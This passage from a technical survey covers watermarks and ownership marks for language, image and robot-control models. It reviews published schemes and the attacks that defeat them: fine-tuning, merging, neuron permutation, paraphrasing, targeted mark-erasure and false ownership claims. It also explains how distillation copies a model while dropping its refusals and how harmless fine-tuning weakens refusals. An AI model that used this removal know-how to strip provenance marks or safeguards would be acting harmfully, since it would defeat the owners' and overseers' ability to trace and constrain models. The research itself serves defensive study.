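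Gu and colleagues then fine-tuned the students on ordinary web text, and the watermark disappeared. They suggest that the method may still suit chat models, because users are less likely to train them further. That seems optimistic, since people have uploaded many altered chat models.

### The unremovability theorem

In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that an attacker can't remove a watermark without ruining the model. Their scheme changes the biases of the last layer, which are fixed numbers that the model adds to each token's score regardless of the context. The developer draws a random number for each token from a normal distribution with standard deviation ε and adds it to that token's bias. This makes the model slightly more likely to generate some tokens and less likely to generate others, always the same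 ones. The list of random numbers is the watermark's key.

One detector checks the model's weights to see whether the biases have shifted in the direction of the key. Another needs only text, and adds up the key's values for all the distinct tokens in it. The sum should be about zero unless the text carries the watermark.

A short calculation shows why guessing doesn't help an attacker. Let w* be the original biases, w the watermarked ones and n the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The attacker adds some change u to w. Writing v for w* − w, the first detector's score is

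(w + u − w*) · (w − w*) = ‖v‖² − u · v.

The first part, ‖v‖², is about nε². The attacker doesn't know v, so u · v is as likely to be negative as positive, and its typical size is ε‖u‖. To cancel the first part, the attacker needs a change of length roughly nε, which is about √n times the length of the developer's noise. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the attacker has to change the biases over 200 times as much as the developer did.

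The first theorem makes this precise by measuring lost quality as the distance from the original biases. If the attacker has to stay within nε/√(log n) of them, the chance of removing the mark becomes negligible as n grows. The theorem assumes that after seeing the watermarked biases, the attacker's uncertainty about each original bias follows a normal distribution with standard deviation ε, centred on the watermarked value. An assumption like this is unavoidable, because an attacker who knew what good text looks like could train a new model and ignore the marked one.

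Another theorem covers detection from text. If an attacker changes only the biases in the last layer, the text detector still succeeds with overwhelming probability, provided that:

- the text contains enough distinct tokens;
- the model had several plausible choices for a fair share of them;
- the altered model's probabilities stay close enough to the original's.

The proof also relies on approximations, such as assuming that changing the biases hardly affects the total used to normalise the model's probabilities.

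A real attacker can change any weight, not just the biases. Christ and colleagues argue informally that someone who succeeded by making other changes could use the result to find a change to the biases alone, but they leave the proof to future work. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raise a more practical objection in *OpenMarkX*, which is that most open language models have no biases in their last layer, including the standard versions of LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral. A developer using this scheme would have to add them, and an attacker could easily find and delete them. Gloaguen and colleagues make the same point and conclude that the mark isn't durable on current models.

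This also violates the first theorem's assumption that the attacker has to guess the original values. If the original model had no biases, the attacker knows that every original value was zero. The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who has read the model's documentation.

Christ and colleagues tested the less informed attacker by adding random noise to the biases of OPT-6.7B, an older open model. When the noise was as large as the watermark, the detection rate stayed above 80% for ε of 0.6 or more. When it was twice as large and ε was 1, the quality of the text fell to 0 out of 100, but the detector still caught at least half of the text. The proof bounds the rate of missed detections by exp(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of distinct tokens. At ε = 0.3, this bound gives little assurance below about 125 distinct tokens, and the great majority of the responses had fewer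 than 100.

### Noise that has no separate component to delete

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) adds the noise to weights that every model already has. The developer picks one layer, draws a random number for each of its weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and adds these numbers to the weights. The list of numbers, ξ, is the key. An attacker who looks at the layer sees only the slightly changed weights and can't tell which part of them is noise.

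For detection, the developer keeps the original model private and uses it to compute g, the gradient of the text's log-probability with respect to the weights in that layer. This gradient is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the text more likely. If the marked model wrote the text, moving the weights by ξ should have made it more likely, so g and ξ should point partly the same way. The test statistic is

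ψ = ξ · g / (σ‖g‖).

This test has a better guarantee against false alarms than most. When someone writes a text without the key, g is independent of ξ. A weighted sum of independent normal numbers is itself normal, so ξ · g has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ‖g‖. ψ therefore has exactly the standard normal distribution, whichever person or other model wrote the text, and a threshold of 2.33 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. Block and colleagues stress this guarantee because schools have wrongly accused students of using AI. The guarantee averages over all the keys a developer might have drawn, so it would still be wise to test the key actually in use on a large sample of human writing.

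More noise makes the mark easier to detect but damages the model. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) show in *MarkTune* that the expected divergence between the marked and original models is at most Cσ²d, where d is the number of weights that carry noise and C depends on how sharply the model's behaviour changes with its weights. At an acceptable level of noise, GaussMark detected 78.8% of 200-token news texts from Qwen3-4B and 71.2% from Llama 2 7B, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

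MarkTune starts with weak noise and strengthens the watermark by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for writing texts with a high ψ. A second training term keeps the writing close to human text or a stronger model's text. Zhao and colleagues chose this term because the usual penalty for moving away from the original model would work directly against the watermark. Detection rose to 96.4% on Qwen and 98.2% on Llama, close to the 98.6% and 99.4% for SynthID, which must run during text generation. Perplexity on Qwen was 5.04, compared with 4.92 for the unmarked model.

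### OpenMark and OpenStamp

Xue and colleagues propose OpenMark to address a weakness in training a model on watermarked text. The student model learns the watermarking rule imperfectly, but the detector still tests for the original rule. OpenMark therefore trains the rule together with the model. A small network takes the last ten words and gives every possible next token a watermark score, and training adjusts both the network and the model until the model can reproduce the rule. The detector then averages the scores of the tokens in a text.

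Xue and colleagues also examined why fine-tuning erases watermarks. They fine-tuned a marked Llama-3-8B on three kinds of text. Watermarked text preserved the mark, ordinary text destroyed it, and so did text written to favour the red tokens. Ordinary writing is full of red tokens, and each one trains the model away from its preference for green. OpenMark prepares for this by minimising

L_sim(θ) + β [ L_anti(θ) − L_anti(θ − α g/‖g‖) ].

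L_sim is the loss for imitating the watermarked teacher. L_anti is the loss on text that favours the red tokens, g is its gradient, and α and β are constants. The term in brackets is the amount by which a single step of training to erase the watermark would reduce L_anti, and training keeps this reduction small. Booster protects refusals in much the same way, by simulating one step of harmful training.

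OpenStamp, from August 2026, puts KGW-like green lists into the last layer without training the rest of the model. The last layer multiplies the model's final activations by a matrix U to get a score for each token. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, replace U with U + ΔW, where

ΔW = G S P.

P converts the activations so that passages with similar meanings end up close together. S uses the result to choose among 254 green lists, usually blending several. G raises the scores of the tokens on the chosen lists. Since each step is a matrix multiplication, the developer can multiply the three together in advance and release only the sum, which leaves no separate part to remove. The lists change with the context, so the mark is harder to work out from the model's text than a fixed preference for certain tokens. Because the lists depend on meaning, a paraphrase tends to keep the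 same ones.

The detector compares how likely the text is under the marked and original models:

LLR = (1/T) Σ_t log [ p_marked(x_t | x_<t) / p_original(x_t | x_<t) ].

OpenStamp detected at least 99% of texts from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B at a 1% false-alarm rate. On Python code, it detected 92% and 84% of samples at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, compared with only 13% and 20% for a model trained on watermarked text.

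Unlike ψ, this ratio has no known distribution for ordinary text. Its usual value depends on who wrote the text, so the developer has to set the threshold from samples. OpenMark has the same limitation, although its false-alarm rate stayed fairly close to the target on other texts. Xue and colleagues set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on human web text, and it wrongly flagged 1.06% of other human texts, 1.28% of texts from the unmarked model and 0.82% of texts from Qwen3-4B.

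Some of OpenStamp's advantage comes from its detector. When Bakshi and colleagues used the likelihood ratio to detect the older watermarks, GaussMark's detection rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 74% to 92% at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. The rates for output biases and for training on watermarked text rose to 100%. A comparison that gives each watermark its own detector therefore partly reflects differences between the detectors.

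### Quantisation, pruning and merging

Gloaguen and colleagues tested the older methods against the changes that people most often make to open models. They watermarked Llama-2-7B, altered it, used it to generate 100 texts of 200 tokens, and counted how many the detector caught. The table gives detection rates in per cent at a 5% false-alarm rate, so a completely removed watermark would still score about 5.

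| Change to the model | Trained on watermarked text | Output biases | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 98 | 99 | 97 |
| Half the weights pruned | 100 | – | 97 |
| Merged halfway with the unmarked original | 50 | 93 | 68 |
| Merged 70% of the way | 17 | 83 | 33 |
| Fine-tuned on web text with LoRA, 500 steps | 76 | 94 | 86 |
| Fine-tuned on web text, all weights, 500 steps | 35 | 24 | 48 |
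| Fine-tuned on web text, all weights, 2,500 steps | 22 | 23 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics, all weights, 2,500 steps | 55 | 51 | 66 |

Quantisation and pruning hardly weaken the watermark. Both are designed to keep the model's output as close as possible to the original, and the watermark is part of that output. The row for quantisation uses one common 4-bit format, and the other formats gave similar results. Bakshi and colleagues confirmed that quantisation has little effect at a 1% false-alarm rate. OpenStamp detected between 99.8% and 100% of texts before and after quantisation to 8 or 4 bits, and the detection rates of the older methods changed by at most about 4 percentage points.

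Merging does far more damage, but the test is harsher than normal practice because it averages the marked model with its unmarked original, which the developer should have kept private. People usually merge models from the same family, and if the first member of the family carried the mark, its descendants would carry some of it too. A mark in the output biases holds up well in this test because the original has no biases, so merging only scales the noise down, and halfway it still has 71% of its strength. Deleting the biases would still remove the mark at once.

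### Fine-tuning on ordinary text

Every method in the table is vulnerable to fine-tuning. After 500 steps of training all the weights on web text, every method detected fewer than half of the texts. The fine-tuning didn't harm the model, whose perplexity stayed about the same or fell. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 100 of which come from the fine-tuned model that had learned its watermark from watermarked text. At these rates, the detector would correctly flag 35 of those 100 and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 that students wrote themselves. Raising the threshold would reduce the false accusations, but the detector would then catch even fewer of the model's essays.

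Training on mathematics left more of the watermark in place when the detector looked for it in news text, but Gloaguen and colleagues found a much larger drop when they tested the same models on mathematics. A watermark fades fastest in the kind of text a model has just trained on, which is also the kind its new owner will probably want it to write. Bakshi and colleagues found the same after one pass of training on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions that also weakens refusals when a model is trained on it. The figures are detection rates for Llama-2-7B in per cent, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

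| Method | News text | Answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on watermarked text | 95.2 | 9.0 |
| GaussMark | 77.5 | 30.1 |
| Output biases | 96.5 | 70.7 |
| OpenStamp | 100 | 69.9 |

On Mistral-7B, OpenStamp was detected in only 45.4% of the answers. The two best methods in the table had an advantage because both put their watermarks in the last layer, and this fine-tuning used LoRA only on the inner layers. In a separate test meant to remove the watermarks, Bakshi and colleagues also trained the last layer, using about 60 million tokens of web text. All the watermarks weakened, and OpenStamp remained the easiest to detect on both models. This test also used LoRA, which removes watermarks more slowly than training all the weights, so OpenStamp may do worse against an attacker with enough memory to train them all.

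An attacker could also throw away the last layer and train a new one. In a test of this attack, the model's perplexity was still 352 after 800 million tokens of training, compared with 15 before the layer was replaced. The attack is rather clumsy, since the existing layer is a much better starting point than random weights.

Xue and colleagues report the most complete results for OpenMark, using Llama-3-8B. The table again shows detection rates in per cent at a 1% false-alarm rate.

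| Change to the model | Trained on watermarked text | OpenMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 92 |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 74 | 79 |
| Half the weights pruned | 66 | 84 |
| Merged halfway with the unmarked original | 12 | 28 |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics, 300 steps | 20 | 43 |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics, 1,500 steps | 8 | 17 |

OpenMark roughly doubles the detection rate after fine-tuning, but its detector still misses five texts in six, so it is of little use on a single text. MarkTune also kept a substantial part of its mark after 1,500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on web text, mainly because the mark was stronger to begin with. Its detection rate fell about as fast as that of the other methods.

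A watermark survives fine-tuning better if the model was first trained on more watermarked text. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2, to imitate a watermarked teacher on about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, detection at a 1% false-alarm rate was 63%, compared with 47% with the usual amount of training. They also trained a model from scratch on the teacher's watermarked predictions, so that it had never learned from unmarked text. After fine-tuning on mathematics, its detection rate on general text was 91%, compared with 48% for the standard method. A developer could in principle do this during pretraining, but nobody has shown that it works for a large model, and Gloaguen and colleagues expect it to be expensive.

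The results of different studies don't agree well. GaussMark's detection rate on an unaltered Llama-2-7B is 71% in one study and 85% in another, both at a 1% false-alarm rate, because the researchers added different amounts of noise to different layers. Researchers who propose a new watermark also choose the settings for the watermarks they compare it with. The ranking of the methods is therefore less certain than the finding that ordinary fine-tuning weakens them all.

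An attacker who fine-tunes a model to remove its watermark can't tell without the key whether the watermark is gone, whereas someone removing refusals can easily see whether the model still refuses. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that developers offer detection as an online service, which would let honest users check a text but would also let attackers check their progress.

Many people will find it easier to rewrite the text than to retrain the model. When Bakshi and colleagues had another language model paraphrase the output of Llama-2-7B, detection rates fell to 91% for OpenStamp, 72% for output biases and 55% for GaussMark. Heavier rewriting lowers detection further. In tests by Zhao and colleagues on Qwen3-4B, a paraphrasing program at a high setting cut the rate to 25% for MarkTune and 7% for SynthID.

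### Image generators

Some image generators build a picture token by token, much as a language model writes text, and can carry a similar watermark. Xue and colleagues tested a watermark that allowed 90% of generated images to be detected at a 1% false-alarm rate and worsened a standard measure of image quality by 4.6%.

Many other generators first produce a compressed description of the picture and then use a separate network, the decoder, to turn it into pixels. In 2023, Fernandez and colleagues introduced Stable Signature, which puts the watermark in the decoder. The developer fine-tunes the decoder until every picture it produces contains the same hidden 48-bit signature, which another network can read. An unmarked picture would match about 24 of the 48 bits by chance, and fewer than one in three million would match at least 41. Users can't avoid the watermark by skipping a step, because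 they need the decoder to get a picture.

An attacker can fine-tune the decoder again. In *Stable Signature Is Unstable* (2024), Hu and colleagues removed the watermark this way while keeping the visual quality of the pictures. The decoder is a small part of an image generator, so attackers can retrain it without changing the part that determines what the picture shows.

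## Marks that show who made a model

An ownership mark identifies the model itself rather than the text it writes. In 2024 a team released a model called Llama3-V without saying that they had adapted it from another developer's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) recount in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that outsiders exposed the connection by questioning the model, and that the team withdrew it. To avoid relying on accidental similarities, a developer can plant a mark, as a pattern in the weights or as secret questions with arranged answers. The marks researchers have tested mostly survive compression and ordinary fine-tuning, but do much worse against attacks on the mark itself.

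### A pattern in the weights

The simplest weight mark changes certain weights slightly and records their positions. An attacker can defeat it by storing the neurons in a different order. Take a small network that computes W₂ ReLU(W₁x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If P is a matrix that reorders the neurons, then

W₂Pᵀ ReLU(PW₁x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x).

Reordering a model's neurons leaves its answers the same but moves the mark, so the owner looks for it in the wrong places. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that someone can reorder all the weights of a language model in this way. In *MeMark* (2026), a study of networks whose neurons communicate in pulses, reordering changed the outputs by less than 0.000003, but the owner's key no longer worked. The researchers could read the mark again only after matching each neuron to its old position.

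A developer can also use this freedom to mark a model by giving each customer a different arrangement of the same weights. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) describes such marks, which need no training. But an attacker can easily erase the customer's identity by rearranging the weights again, according to *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The mark proposed in that paper relies on invariants, which are quantities that don't change when the weights are rearranged or rescaled.

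In an attention layer, the matrices W_q and W_k turn each token's stored list of numbers, its embedding, into queries and keys. Besides doubling one and halving the other, an attacker can replace W_q with W_qB and W_k with W_k(B⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible matrix B, without changing the model's answers. The product of the two matrices also stays the same:

W_qB (W_k(B⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = W_qBB⁻¹W_kᵀ = W_qW_kᵀ.

To insert the mark, the owner uses this product and a secret set of tokens to compute a small matrix A with t rows. The owner then picks 50 other embeddings, shuffles the entries of each into a secret order to get a list m, and changes t of those entries so that A·m equals zero. Changing t entries is enough because it gives t unknowns for t equations. The model stores the changed entries scaled down, so they hardly affect its answers. Llama3-8B averaged 65.6 on ten tests both with and without the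 mark.

To find the mark, the owner needs the suspect model's weights, the secret orders and the original embeddings. The original embeddings help to undo any reordering. The owner recomputes A·m for each of the 50 embeddings, once with the secret order and many times with random ones. An embedding counts as a hit if the secret order's result is among the 20% closest to zero, and 30 hits count as a match.

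A wrong key has a 20% chance of a hit at each embedding, so it should get about 10 hits. If the embeddings are independent, its chance of reaching 30 is

Σ_{k=30}^{50} C(50,k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

With 100,000 customers, each with their own key, the chance that at least one wrong key matches is about 0.007%. This figure assumes that the 50 tests are independent, which is questionable because they all use the same matrix A, so an owner should also try many wrong keys on real models.

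Guo and colleagues fine-tuned marked models on three amounts of data, with five passes through each. The table shows the percentage of embeddings that were still hits, taking the worse of two versions of the mark. A match requires 60%.

| Model | 10,000 examples | 50,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 100 | 92 | 76 |
| Phi3-4B | 100 | 100 | 84 |
| Llama3-8B | 100 | 100 | 76 |

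With a variant for many customers, detection once fell to 64%, only two hits above the threshold. Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits left detection at 100% in all but one case, where it fell to 84%. Pruning 10% of the neurons hardly affected detection. Guo and colleagues also averaged the weights of differently marked copies, as customers might if they conspired to remove the marks. With one choice of settings, the team could still identify all the customers when eight had pooled their copies.

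Harsher pruning removes whole parts of a network, which changes the shape of its matrices. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared how well fingerprints, which identify a model by properties it already has, survive this kind of pruning. When Llama-2-7B was pruned this way, a fingerprint that compares weights directly lost almost all its similarity to the original. A fingerprint based on invariants, which don't change when weights are rearranged, scored below 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match, because pruning removes weights that the invariants depend on.

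### Secret questions with arranged answers

A company that sells access to a model rarely lets a rival inspect its weights, so the rival can look for a mark only by asking questions. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, designed a mark for this situation. The owner writes ten questions, which are either random tokens or natural questions that hardly anyone would ask, and a list of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure". A hash function, which turns any text into a number that nobody can predict without computing it, assigns an answer to each question:

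answer number = Hash(this question, all ten questions, the answer list) mod 256.

The owner then fine-tunes the model until it gives each arranged answer at least 90% of the time, while a second loss term keeps its other behaviour close to the original. The training also varies the system prompt. Without this step, an instruction to talk like a pirate was enough to hide the mark.

Two correct answers out of ten count as a match. Unmarked models gave a particular arranged answer less than once in 1,000 times. Taking 1 in 1,000 as the chance and treating the questions as independent, the probability that an unmarked model gets two or more right is

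1 − 0.999¹⁰ − 10 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.0000448,

or about 1 in 22,000.

Quantisation to 8 bits lowered the probability of the arranged answers by less than 2.5%. Fine-tuning did more damage. After three passes through a medical dataset, one version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed 25 rounds of questions for a 99% chance of two correct answers. Repeating the questions also gives an unmarked model more chances to give the arranged answers. If its chance were 1 in 1,000 per answer, 25 rounds would raise the risk of a false match to about 2.4%. The measured chance for this model was far below 1 in 1,000, but an owner who repeats the questions has to recalculate the risk.

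Some marks of this type need no training. *VertMark* (Cheng, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses the owner's identity and private key to select rare words, then replaces each rare word's embedding with a slightly altered copy of a common word's embedding. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it the same question twice, once with the common word and once with the rare one, and checks whether the answers agree.

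The size of a change matters as much as its type. *EditMF* (2025) tests merging by averaging a marked model with its unmarked original, with the marked model contributing 10%, 50% or 90%. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) prunes models by 20% and 50%, and fine-tunes them on four datasets, using roughly the same number of tokens from each so that differences reflect the kind of data rather than the amount.

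### Attacks aimed at the mark

Ordinary changes damage a mark only by accident, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MEraser*, deliberately erased marks that rely on secret questions. They used fewer than 1,000 training examples, and the models kept their performance.

Nasery and colleagues tested ten marks and fingerprints against a thief who has the model's weights and sells access to it. The thief knows how the marking method works but not which questions are secret. They measured an attack's success as the share of secret questions that no longer give the owner a match. The best attacks reached 100% against eight of the methods, 94% against another and 65% against the last, usually while reducing the model's usefulness by less than a tenth.

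Most of these methods failed for one of two reasons. Some train the model to memorise answers, which it then gives with unusual confidence, so the thief's service can recognise and suppress them. Making the model less confident doesn't solve this, because ordinary fine-tuning then erases the mark more easily. Other methods use questions that look like gibberish, which the service can refuse. The method that held up best puts a statistical watermark in the model's text when it writes about a chosen subject, so the owner doesn't need to see an exact answer. Nasery and colleagues recommend natural questions, looser checks, and marks independent enough that finding one doesn't reveal the rest.

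An attack can defeat most of the owner's questions and still leave strong evidence of who made the model. When the owner of a Chain & Hash model accepted the arranged answer anywhere in a reply, the attack defeated 95% of 128 questions, leaving about six matches. If chance matches were still as rare as 1 in 1,000, an unmarked model would produce at least six matches in fewer than one in 100 million tests. This looser check makes chance matches more common, so the owner would have to measure their rate first, but the evidence could still be strong.

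Removing a mark is worthwhile only if the stripped model is better than one the thief could get legally for the same money. As with refusals, a removal test must limit how much usefulness the model can lose, because almost anyone can remove a mark by ruining the model. In tests by Guo and colleagues, detection of the weight mark fell at high pruning rates, but beyond 30% the models were also much less accurate. A thief could instead have another model paraphrase every answer, which cut the Chain & Hash mark to two matches in ten, the minimum for a claim. But paraphrasing adds a cost to every question, and Russinovich and colleagues point out that a thief with a good enough paraphrasing model could use that model instead of the stolen one.

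### Finding out which key a model carries

A developer who gives each customer a differently marked copy also wants to know whose copy leaked. In June 2026, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, tested this separately from detection, on two models that control robots from camera images and instructions. Such a model starts from random noise z and turns it into movements. At certain moments the owner replaces z with

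√(1 − β²) z + βr,

where r is noise generated from a secret key and β sets the strength of the mark. The mixture has the same distribution as ordinary noise, so it doesn't stand out to anyone without the key. To check a suspect robot, the owner records its movements, uses the original model to estimate the noise behind them, and compares the estimate with r.

Detection means checking whether one particular key is present. Identification is harder because the right key has to score higher than 32 others. With 16 recorded runs, the researchers detected and identified the key every time on all four combinations of model and robot. With a single run, they identified the right key only 23% of the time on the hardest combination. The table shows the results for that combination after changes to the model, in per cent and again with 16 runs.

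| Change to the model | Mark detected at a 1% false-alarm rate | Right key ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA | 100 | 100 |
| Quantised to 8 bits | 94 | 88 |
| Pruned by 30% | 56 | 54 |

Ranking the keys assumes that the suspect model carries one of them. When the test also had to reject unmarked models, it identified the right key in 99% of cases before pruning and 3% after.

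In a further test, an attacker with the weights and the detector fine-tuned the model to hide its key. In the attacker's best result, correct identification fell from 99.9% to 57.0% and the robot's success at its tasks fell from 82% to 66%, but detection remained almost perfect. The owner could still prove where the model came from, but could no longer reliably tell which customer had leaked it. Like KGW, this mark depends on the program that runs the model, so it wouldn't protect an open-weight model.

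### Claiming someone else's model

A dishonest developer can use the same tests to claim a model that someone else made. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, describe how registration can help. Before any dispute, developers compute a cryptographic commitment from their identity, model, secret questions and answers, and publish it with a date. The commitment is a short code that fixes its contents without revealing them. A judge later checks that:

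- the accuser's own model gives the arranged answers;
- the suspect model gives them too;
- the questions, answers and model match the commitment;
- the accuser's commitment is older than the suspect's, if the suspect made one.

Registration stops someone who downloads a model, plants a mark in it and claims to have made it, as long as the real developer registered first. The real owner's mark also helps because, as Guo and colleagues explain, an impostor who adds a second mark leaves the first in place. If the impostor then subtracts the second mark and presents the result as the "original", that version still carries the real owner's mark.

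Chain & Hash needs a dated commitment as well as a hash. The chance of matching all ten answers by luck is negligible, but a claim needs only two. Suppose an innocent model already answers ten ordinary questions with words from the list. Each answer has a 1 in 256 chance of being the one the hash assigns, so about one set of questions in 1,500 would pass by luck, and a computer can try that many almost instantly. A dated commitment prevents the claimant from searching for a passing set after seeing the innocent model's answers.

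A claimant can still register questions designed to fool models that don't exist yet. An image with small, carefully chosen changes can mislead many separately trained classifiers in the same way. Liu and colleagues registered such images as secret questions and made successful false claims against every marking method they tested, including claims on Amazon's image-recognition service. They tested only image classifiers, so their results don't show how easily this would work on language models. *FIT-Print* (2025) also reports that registration doesn't prevent such claims, and proposes fingerprints tied to a chosen target. Requiring one particular wrong answer makes false claims harder, but Liu and colleagues succeeded against methods that required it.

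The more matches a judge requires, the harder it is for a false accusation to succeed, but the easier it is for a thief who has damaged the mark to escape. Liu and colleagues consider it most sensible to average the scores of independent models and known copies, and to set the threshold before hearing any claim. A judge could also test the accuser's questions on several unrelated models. If the questions "prove" that the accuser owns all of them, they are no evidence against the suspect.

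## Copying a model through its answers

Someone without a model's weights can copy the model by training another one on its answers. The copy inherits a safeguard or watermark only if it shows in those answers. Text watermarks often pass to the copy, but a copier who expects one can remove most of it and keep what the copy has learned, and can avoid copying refusals even more easily.

### Recovering weights and imitating answers

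Extraction can mean working out a model's parameters or training another model to behave like it. Working out the parameters is easy for very simple models. If a service returns the exact score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, a copier can submit three suitable inputs and solve the resulting equations for all three parameters, w₁, w₂ and b.

A language model has many layers with nonlinear steps between them, so its answers don't give such simple equations for most of its weights. The last layer is a partial exception. It multiplies a list of d activations by a matrix U with one row for every token in the vocabulary, so every list of scores the model can produce is a weighted sum of U's d columns. With enough complete lists, an attacker can work out d, and also U up to multiplication by an unknown d-by-d matrix. In Llama-3-8B, U holds about 525 million weights, or 6.5% of the total. In the version with 405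 billion weights, it holds about 0.5%. Recovering U is much harder if the service returns only text, or probabilities for a handful of tokens.

Someone who can only question a model also can't distinguish it from other models that always give the same answers, such as a copy that stores its neurons in a different order. An ownership mark that depends on the position of certain weights would therefore not reappear in weights worked out from the model's answers.

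Distillation avoids these problems because the student only has to imitate the teacher. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, explains in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that authorised distillation can train the student on the teacher's probabilities or internal activations as well as its answers. A company can do this with its own model or an open one with a permissive licence. A rival who pays for access to a chatbot usually sees only text.

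### What the student learns from each kind of output

A student that trains on answers alone minimises −log p_S(y), summed over the tokens y that the teacher wrote. Averaged over many answers, this loss is

E[−log p_S(y)] = H(p_T) + D_KL(p_T ‖ p_S),

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities and H is the entropy of the teacher's. The student can't change H, so training can only reduce the divergence. With enough answers, text alone therefore pulls the student towards the teacher's full probabilities. It takes more data, though. If the teacher writes "big" 60% of the time and "large" 40%, one list of probabilities contains both numbers, while one answer contains a single word.

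A student trained on a teacher's internal features, the activations at a chosen layer, learns to reproduce them but may never learn the teacher's exact output. In *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*, Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026) tested this on image classifiers by putting one mark in the features and another in the class scores. Each student carried only the mark from whichever of the two it had imitated.

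### Whether the copy refuses

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes illicit copies of Claude as "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. This is a company's judgement about its rivals' products, not a test result, but it fits how distillation works. A student model learns to refuse from its teacher only if it trains on the teacher's refusals. Someone copying a model's programming skill collects few refusals and can delete those.

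Training a student model on another model's harmless answers can also weaken refusals the student already had. In 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of answers from an older OpenAI model, weakened Llama-2's refusals. This evidence is indirect because the experiments were not meant to copy the OpenAI model. Later tests with other harmless data found much smaller effects.

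*Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding by Cloud and colleagues that a teacher model can pass on behavioural traits through data with no visible connection to them, but only to a student that began with the same weights. A student that a rival built on its own base model wouldn't inherit the teacher's refusals this way.

The teacher's refusals still limit what the copier can collect. If the teacher won't explain how to make a poison, the student can't learn the method from its answers. Refusals offer less protection against hacking, because much of the skill is ordinary programming, which the teacher doesn't refuse to demonstrate.

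### Why a watermark passes to the student

A student model trained on KGW-watermarked text reduces its loss by choosing green tokens as often as its teacher does. It learns this like any other feature of the teacher's style, without the watermark's key. Researchers call this effect radioactivity.

The teacher's owner can then apply the usual watermark test to text from a suspect model. Detection is easier than with a single essay because the owner can ask the suspect model thousands of questions and pool the answers. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-7b on 200,000 questions and answers from a watermarked teacher, GLM-4-9b-chat, and tested up to a million tokens of Llama's output. They used two watermarks, KGW and Google's SynthID, and varied how many preceding tokens determined which words the watermark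 favoured. The table gives the median probability that unmarked text would score at least as high.

| Preceding tokens used | KGW | SynthID |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰ | below 10⁻⁸⁸⁰ |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

When the watermark's rule depends on one preceding token, the evidence of copying is overwhelming. When it depends on three, the student model again has too many lists to learn, and neither watermark is detectable even in a million tokens, although nobody tried to remove it. A company that wants to catch copiers therefore needs a simple rule, but a simple rule is also easier for outsiders to work out.

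### Removing the inherited mark

Pan and colleagues tested three classes of countermeasure. In the first, the copier paraphrases the teacher's answers before training, without knowing anything about the watermark. In the second, the copier estimates which words the watermark favours and uses the estimate to guide the paraphrasing. In the third, the copier trains on the original answers and uses the same estimate to correct the student's word choices as the student writes. None of these requires the key or access to a detector. The table shows the results for KGW with one preceding token, using 30,000 tokens of the student's text.

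| Countermeasure | Chance that unmarked text scores as high | Conversation score (out of 10) | Science questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 3.99 | 44.0% |
| Plain paraphrasing | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 | 42.8% |
| Guided paraphrasing | 0.74 | 2.94 | 41.0% |
| Correction while writing | 0.012 | 4.02 | 43.7% |
| Llama-7b before distillation | – | 2.64 | 41.8% |

Plain paraphrasing left strong evidence of copying. Guided paraphrasing removed that evidence, but the student kept only about a fifth of its gain in conversation and ended up slightly worse at science than before distillation. Correction while writing preserved the gains. Across six watermark settings, it lowered the conversation score by at most 5%, while the two kinds of paraphrasing lowered it by 15% to 51%. It took 3.6 hours of preparation on eight data-centre processors, compared with 32 to 37 hours for paraphrasing,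 but it slightly slowed the student's writing.

The mark and the knowledge separate because they depend on different amounts of context. KGW's preference after the word "the" is the same in a recipe and a legal contract, but what a student has learned to write next depends on the whole passage. Roughly, distillation changes the student's probabilities by

Δ(text) ≈ m(last few tokens) + k(whole text),

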